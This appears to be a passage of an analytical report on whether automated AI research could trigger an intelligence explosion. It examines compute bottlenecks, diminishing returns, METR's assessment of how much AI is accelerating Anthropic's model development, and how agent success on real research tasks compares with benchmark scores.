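The severity of the compute shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. If every idea needs one large experiment, with no substitute, the elasticity is 0 and extra researchers are useless without extra chips. If researchers can avoid most large experiments by thinking harder, designing experiments better or using small models, the elasticity is high. The formula with equal exponents falls between these cases. The table shows how much research output grows when labour grows and compute stays fixed, if the two inputs start out equally important.

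| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as much labour | 1,000 times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 330-fold |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding labour cannot raise output past a certain limit. AI progress could then explode on a fixed stock of chips only if a constant number of human researchers could have made it explode without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, compute is no longer a decisive obstacle and the threshold for r returns to 1.

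Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using far more compute per researcher, then compute and researchers are good substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58.

Their second approach counted experiments close in size to the leading models, rather than raw computing power, and gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. The results conflict because a single calculation became cheaper, while a full-size experiment became more expensive as models grew. Companies shifted their spending towards compute, which looks like switching to a cheaper substitute if compute is priced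 by the calculation, but like paying more for something they couldn't do without if it is priced by the experiment.

Neither number is reliable, and the second is less reliable than the first. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. When the calculation also adjusts for training compute, almost the only variation left for prices to explain is in staff numbers. The true ratio is also very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. If the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor, the estimated elasticity wouldn't change, but it would if the true ratio changed over time. The data set also has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one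 year.

A company could produce better evidence by randomly giving its teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make such experiments cheaper, or simply asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

AI might also get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If researchers can predict a full-size result from a run a thousandth of the size, they can test a thousand times as many ideas on the same chips. This ability doesn't change the conditions for an explosion unless it keeps improving.

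The supply of compute needn't stay fixed either. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish a software loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology or chip production. Those two loops would ease the compute shortage, but they depend on factories, so they would probably take longer.

### Work that only people can do

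AI may also take over research one task at a time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this case and finds that acceleration needs two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, but if people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks limit how fast research can go. Greater capability lets AI take over more tasks from people, but the same computing power is then spread over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for acceleration to occur.

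If people must do a tenth of the work and nothing can substitute for it, research can go at most ten times as fast, however many AI systems do the rest. Halving the human share doubles that limit. If other tasks can partly make up for the human ones, the limit is higher and rises faster as the human share shrinks.

To estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking, the paper assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. It takes the spread of task lengths from 96 METR tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people, so a human share of 50% would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

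The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both were above 1 in 49% of cases. According to the paper, this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, especially the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

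The capability estimate is probably too high for real research, since much of that work has no automatic scoring. The simulations also leave out the computing power that experiments need, and including it would lower the 49%.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The most common objection is that research in almost every field yields less over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has needed ever more research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

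The objection is right that ideas get harder to find, but r already accounts for this. In chips, the best-known example, research effort rose 18-fold over four decades, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled more than twenty times. That implies an r of about 5, far above the threshold. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy imply an r of only about 0.3. Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how much harder research gets compared with how much each advance adds to the workforce, and this differs enormously between fields.

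The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that bottlenecks and limited resources tend to slow growth, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement in abilities such as chess. The chess comparison is weak, because each equal gain in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. His doubt about whether acceleration could last is harder to answer, because each idea can be found only once and AI researchers have already used some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

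Past estimates of r may therefore be too high for later research. Diminishing returns can end an explosion, but software efficiency can still rise a lot first. For example, if r starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 with every doubling of effort, it reaches 1 after five doublings. The acceleration ends at that point, after software efficiency has risen about 90-fold.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

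Chollet's essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) argues that a brain can't do much on its own. What people achieve depends on their bodies, tools, culture and circumstances, so a far more intelligent brain in the same surroundings wouldn't achieve proportionately more. On this view, intelligence grows only as fast as the civilisation around it.

This is a good argument against the idea that a machine could become vastly more capable just by thinking. It applies less well to AI research, where the surroundings are mostly code, data and chips, and an AI system can run an experiment and read the result entirely on a computer. But AI research still needs experiments, as Chollet argues, and the compute bottleneck limits how many can be run.

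His argument is stronger for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in other work. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at mathematics, programming and optimising software while a lack of data limits its progress in medicine or management.

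### Training runs and other slow steps

Training a new generation of AI can take months. If every generation took three months, there could be at most four a year, and progress could accelerate only if each one brought a larger gain than the last. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make training and experiments faster.

A developer can't use the same improvement twice, though. Doubling the efficiency of training allows either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. If the developer splits each doubling evenly between the two, a 90-day run shrinks to 64 days, then 45, then 32, and infinitely many runs would fit into about 307 days. The arithmetic still allows acceleration, but with smaller steps between generations.

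If some part of the work can't get faster, it limits how often new generations of AI can arrive. For example, if every generation needs 30 days of safety testing and data collection, new ones can't arrive more than about twelve times a year. Rules that require such tests would have the same effect.

### Spurts and ceilings

AI is likely to speed up some kinds of research much more than others, which can produce a short burst of progress. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55. Making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total to just over 50, so the whole process never becomes more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts". They also give the example of a low-level program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity,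 so its efficiency can at most double.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research to picking apples with the help of a robot that can reach only the lower branches. More robots empty those branches sooner, but people still have to pick the higher apples. A robot that reaches higher starts another burst of fast picking. A series of these bursts could look like steady growth, so a few months of fast progress are weak evidence of an explosion.

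A fixed stock of chips may also limit what better algorithms can do. The previous section described evidence that some algorithmic improvements work well only at large scale. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further does nothing until the developer gets more chips. The evidence doesn't show that AI is this close to such a limit. Researchers may have found improvements that work at large scale because companies kept increasing compute, and they might look for different ones if it stopped growing.

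Every software explosion must eventually end because any task requires some minimum amount of computing. The distance to that limit can matter more than r. If r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes one month, software that can improve only eightfold reaches its limit in about two and a half months. With the same first doubling but r = 0.7 and no nearby limit, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet software improves 32-fold in ten months. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden combined uncertainty about r, the initial jump and the distance to the limit. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

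### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present loop, in which people still do much of the research, can already sustain an acceleration without any growth in staff or compute. They multiply three effects and check whether the product is above 1:

1. How much more efficient the software becomes with more research. They assume that efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year, which gives r = 1.
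2. How much capability rises with efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. How much research effort rises with capability. Hardly any data exist on this effect.

With the first two values, the product passes 1 if each additional index point raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so the product would pass 1 only if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

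For comparison, Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold uplift in their own labour, which is about 9% per point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and an uplift in labour raises total research effort by less, because research also needs compute. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough.

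The conclusion is sensitive to r. If r were 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the loop would just pass it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on the effect of the latest models. If the uplift doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9%, but the latest models would be adding 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been increasing.

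In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They list bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

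## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and the help its researchers get from AI is now probably the main reason. The estimate of the speedup comes from benchmark scores, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The explanation is harder to judge because most of the evidence for it is secret.

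The acceleration factor is how much faster overall capability progress is than in an earlier period. It is easily confused with the labour uplift, which is how much faster researchers work because of AI. The labour uplift has to be much larger than the acceleration it causes, because progress also depends on computing power.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined data at Anthropic that AI companies normally keep private. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

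In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, the history of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, though the interviews left out the most sensitive topics.

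METR reached these conclusions:

- Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3.
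- Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR says it is confident of this.
- AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.
- METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it is not confident in this conclusion.

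The 1.9 figure comes from fitting lines to scores, while "about twice" is the judgement of most of the METR staff on the project, who still disagree among themselves. METR says a large acceleration seemed unlikely beforehand, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. The team accepted the conclusion despite these reasons to doubt it, which makes the conclusion slightly more credible.

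The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase and everything else for about 0.2.

That split is hard to combine with a steady pace since October 2025. If AI caused only 30% of the acceleration at first, other causes added about 0.6 to the pace in late 2025 but add only 0.2 now. They would have had to fade just as AI's contribution grew, which could have happened if Anthropic was using up a one-off gain. The pace may also have kept rising within the year, in which case a single slope of 1.9 understates the current pace. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased recently.

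### How firm the factor of two is

The estimate depends a lot on how one analyses the scores. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models gave 1.4, for reasons given in the section on combined scores.

The newest models strongly influence the result, and nobody outside Anthropic can test them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased systems, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 without the newest internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

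The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before the change, so growth 1.9 times as fast is about 29 points a year. If the normal pace for a company in Anthropic's position was 20 points a year, recent growth would be only 1.4 times as fast as normal. METR gives this as one reason its estimate might be too high. Another is that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may be a poor measure of research judgement or other work that only people can assess.

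The error could also be in the opposite direction. METR says that growth in the index has sometimes understated the growth in what models achieve outside tests, and that further automation could speed up progress again.

Redaction makes the explanation harder to check than the measurement. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It admits that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to trust its judgement far more than would be ideal. The 1.9 has an interval and a known method, but readers have almost no way to check the 80%.

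### The August risk report and the threshold

METR published a second report on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In the public version of that risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but said the factor was still below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, whereas a reader of the public version could easily have imagined 1.3. METR concluded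 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic has written it into its own rules. Cotra summarises the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

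1. The company observes or expects overall capability progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly the result of AI automating that research, and not of faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic stated in its early-November filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the company has already met it.

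The policy's wording could support either view. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest rate sustained before AI helped, whereas METR compared it with the average over a period that may have been slow. On the policy's comparison, the factor would be below 1.9 if Anthropic had ever sustained a faster pace than that average. But the policy also counts acceleration that the company only expects, and "plausibly" is a low standard for proving the cause. A company that expects its next models to help more than its current ones would find it hard to argue that it is clearly below the threshold.

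Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown competitors how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the threshold.

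### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra relates these two speedups in three steps.

Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms, and AI researchers mostly improve the algorithms. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year, with half coming from each source. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, it still adds 7.5 points a year. For the total to reach 30, algorithms must add 22.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms had originally supplied two thirds of the progress, they would need to add only 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

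If compute for experiments stays on its old path, the equal weights from the previous section mean the required labour uplift is the square of the gain in algorithmic progress. A gain of 2 to 3 times therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

The uplift also has to keep growing as the easy ideas run out. Cotra estimates that after several months it would need to be about 10, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

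A tenfold uplift speeds up research more than having ten times as many staff would, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

The first two steps fit into one formula. Let g be the overall pace that AI alone produces, relative to the old one, and a the share of the earlier progress that came from algorithms. Then

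labour uplift = (1 + (g − 1)/a)²

*My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of around 60% or 80% for *a*. The working figures in the section on computing power put it nearer 40%. The table shows the uplift each combination requires, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace from AI alone | a = 40% | a = 60% | a = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1.7 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
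| 2 | 12 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 36 | 19 | 12 |

METR's central figures, a pace of 1.9 with 80% of the increase due to AI, imply a value of roughly 1.7. The table's row for 1.7 gives uplifts of 3.5 to 7.6. Uplifts across the whole table run from about 2 to 36, so Cotra's figure of 10 is one reasonable value in a very wide range.

The result depends just as much on the equal weights for labour and compute. Making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast takes an uplift of 6.3 with equal weights, 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7 on labour, and 21 with an exponent of 0.3. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, even an unlimited uplift may not be enough. With the elasticity of 0.5 from the previous section, unlimited labour can only double the pace of algorithmic research, which is short of the 2.5 needed. So if METR is right about the cause, either experiments limit Anthropic's research less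 than this elasticity implies, or AI has also helped researchers learn more from each experiment.

The same essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, had earlier estimated that AI made engineers about 1.6 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The formula converts an uplift of 1.6 into an overall pace of 1.16 if algorithms supply 60% of progress, or 1.21 if they supply 80%. The two authors' conversions are therefore close, and most of the gap between 1.2 and 2 comes from their different starting estimates.

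### Do researchers know how much faster they are?

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, people using the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express adds that this is double what staff reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

The staff's estimates have climbed quickly. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a median of 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and an average of 4 for Mythos Preview. Todd found the rate of increase impressive but doubted the absolute numbers, because the survey was informal and over-represented the heaviest users. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true uplift at about 1.6 when the staff said 4. If staff still overestimated by the same factor in October, their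 estimate of 12 would correspond to a true uplift of about 5, which is within Cotra's range of 4 to 9 but only half of her final figure.

People may exaggerate the speedup because they think of the tasks AI helps with most. If a researcher spends half the week on tasks that AI makes 12 times as fast, and AI doesn't affect the rest, the week's work goes only 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift more strictly, as one that would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI systems and losing them but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, meetings included. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview was that useful, and would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it had believed the claim.

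METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who finishes code in a tenth of the time may then have to wait for a reviewer or for a chip to become available.

METR had made similar criticisms in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's previous risk report. METR said that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

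The best-known example of that research is a randomised trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the measured slowdown is out of date. But the trial still shows that developers can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on work they have just done.

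METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and said in February 2026 that AI now probably does speed developers up. It couldn't measure by how much, partly because developers who rely on AI are reluctant to take on tasks that they might have to do without it. If a developer has two tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for only one of them, AI saves a quarter of the total time. But if the developer keeps that task out of the trial, the trial finds no saving. Task times are also hard to measure when developers use several agents at once. If three agents work on different tasks during the same hour, it isn't clear whether each task took an hour or twenty minutes.

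People report smaller gains from AI in the value of their work than in their speed. In a METR survey published in May 2026, users of AI tools said they worked about three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Both can be true, because someone who makes ten charts in the time three used to take may need only four of them, so the value of their work rises less than their speed.

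The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weaker support than it seems. Each number could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so they could easily be close by chance.

### Counting code and finished work

Records of what people produced don't depend on their impressions, which can be faulty. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned that this overstates the real gain.

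Kwa (2026) finds that if every line is as useful and as concise as before, the extra code implies a researcher uplift above 2 in all the standard economic models he tried. In a simple version, where coding makes up a share s of research and everything else stays the same, the uplift is 8^s. That is 2.0 if coding is a third of the job and 2.8 if it is half.

The estimate depends mostly on the assumption about quality. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same function, the real increase in code is fourfold, and a coding share of a third gives an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa calls the conclusion his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The figure describes the spring of 2026, before the unreleased models that METR examined.

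Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, although its own models made the ratings. Even if the work Claude leads took no human time, people would still have to do the other 74%, so research could go at most about 1.35 times as fast. A much larger speedup would have to come from AI helping with the work people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI mostly assists them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

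People still choose the goals. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. A twelvefold uplift would require AI to save time on those choices too, or to let people try so many options that choosing well matters less.

### What else could have caused the acceleration

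Another possible explanation is that Anthropic put more resources into its research. METR ruled out only one version of this, faster growth in training compute. Anthropic could also have bought more compute for experiments, hired more people, and paid for more training data and more reinforcement learning tasks. METR had data on several of these inputs and presumably allowed for them when it arrived at 80%, but the public can't see how.

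Modest increases in these inputs would change the result considerably. The table assumes that algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast and that labour and experiment compute matter equally. It shows the labour uplift AI must provide if Anthropic also has more experiment compute than it would have had on its old trend.

| Experiment compute, relative to the old trend | Labour uplift needed |
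|---|---|
| on trend | 6.3 |
| 1.5 times | 4.2 |
| twice | 3.1 |
| 4 times | 1.6 |

If compute were four times what was expected, the uplift Greenblatt estimated earlier would be enough to explain the whole acceleration. Extra hiring would also reduce the uplift needed to explain it. In the spring, Todd had already considered a jump in compute as an alternative explanation for the previous months' faster progress.

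Anthropic may also have caught up by adopting methods that competitors found first, which needs no help from AI. Catching up accounted for a quarter of its gain on the public index between November 2025 and June 2026, according to the estimate in the section on combined scores.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to attribute the speedup to AI labour or to spending. AI researchers run on chips, so a company that spends ten times as much on its agents has both more AI labour and a larger budget. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their own models as ordinary users do. If the uplift comes mainly from spending at that scale, AI is still doing the work, but the acceleration will fade when the budget stops growing. If it comes mainly from better models, each generation can strengthen the next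 on the same budget. The conditions for self-improvement from the previous section apply only in this second case.

METR's explanation still seems more likely than one based on inputs alone, because its staff saw the compute and hiring data and were willing to attribute much of the acceleration in late 2025 to other causes. But an AI contribution of half instead of 80% would also fit all the public evidence. At an overall pace of 1.9, that would lower the pace from AI alone to 1.45 and the labour uplift to between 2.4 and 4.5.

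### Data that would settle the cause

Anthropic could publish indexes of its staff, experiment compute, spending on data and spending on AI agents, each set to 100 in October 2025. Competitors would learn much less from these than from a description of its methods. If staff and experiment compute stayed on their old trends while algorithms improved faster, growth in those inputs would not explain the faster improvement. A separate series for algorithms, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed score, would show whether the gain came from research or from larger training runs.

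*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than wages. This share should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it also rises when a company buys more chips for experiments. It is therefore useful for measuring automation only if companies count those chips separately from the ones that run AI researchers. The paper also proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, which would show whether AI has taken over whole parts of the job or only speeds up tasks like typing.

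An experiment would be more convincing than any of these records. Anthropic finished several internal models between July and October, and it could give the next one to a random half of its teams a month before the others. If a new model raises the labour uplift from 6 to 12, as the staff polls suggest, the teams that have it should complete about twice as much work as the others, as long as they have enough compute for their experiments. Even crude measures of output would show a difference that large. The company would lose some speed for a month, which should be acceptable if its statements about slowing down are sincere.

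Comparing Anthropic with other companies could help test the two explanations. A competitor that increased its spending as fast as Anthropic, but had weaker AI to help its researchers, should show a similar acceleration if the rival explanation is right and a smaller one if METR's is.

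## Checking test scores against real work

AI systems are getting better at work that people need done, but their performance on it started well below their test scores and hasn't caught up. Results that customers and shareholders would notice have improved even less. This matters for choosing between the three curves because much of the evidence for acceleration comes from tests. For example, METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast is based on well-specified tasks, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

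### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI has published the most detailed data on real work from inside an AI company. Its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, in their daily work. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by estimates of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. The charts leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

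Success rates rose in several of these groups between January and July. But people often had to help, intervening at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. In November, OpenAI gave estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

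This is fast improvement on real tasks, though the success rates are less certain than they look. If 30 of every 100 tasks have no clear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the other 70, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The classifier may also miss some failures, since TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

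### Some kinds of work go much better than others

The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The next table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some of the table's categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
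| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users (inference code) | 25% |

Ease of checking doesn't explain this ranking. Agents do worst at inference code, even though a computer can test whether it works and how fast it runs, and they do well at communication, which is much harder to score. The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty, because watching a training run for four hours may take more patience than skill.

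The spread in success rates makes the trend harder to interpret because researchers have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents do only two kinds of work, and always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference code tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the models. Monitoring and technical help were among the uses that grew most between January and August. But researchers also began delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would push success rates down.

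OpenAI warned in November that changes in which tasks people delegate to AI may explain part of the improvement. The company could remove much of the doubt by publishing success rates for a fixed mix of tasks, as statisticians do when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods.

### Naam's sixteen minutes

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, thinks data like these undermine the case for an imminent intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expected very rapid progress, and admitted that he could be underestimating AI, as many forecasters had before him.

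Naam's November essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares real work with tests. He estimated that the longest real tasks agents can complete 80% of the time take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He then used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the same 80% horizon on METR's tests. It was almost nine hours for OpenAI and about six for Google, which is 33 and 41 times longer than on real work.

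Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the gap is widening.

The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the horizon on real work will reach today's benchmark estimate in 20 months if it doubles every four months, or in about eight years if it doubles every 19 months.

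Other sceptics have made similar arguments. A critic of the writer Richard Hanania said that extrapolating METR's horizons and the ECI gives very short timelines. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cited Naam's chart as a reason to distrust such graphs. Marcus had objected in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that 50% success is a low bar when unreliability is the main problem with generative AI.

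Naam acknowledges that METR knew its task times were for generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. AI 2027 also warned that its task lengths might not carry over to real work. Naam still thinks a gap of more than tenfold between test scores and real work is too large for these caveats to explain.

### How far the 80% horizon can be trusted

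OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's formula, odds of success = (h/t)^b, has two unknowns, the 50% horizon h and the exponent b, so success rates at two known task lengths t determine both. The calculation below treats the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
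| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data show fast growth at 50% success and hardly any at 80%. Agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve (b fell from 1.0 to 0.66). On a flatter curve, the 80% point lies further below the 50% point, and this cancelled most of the gain at 80%.

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he had already raised his figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

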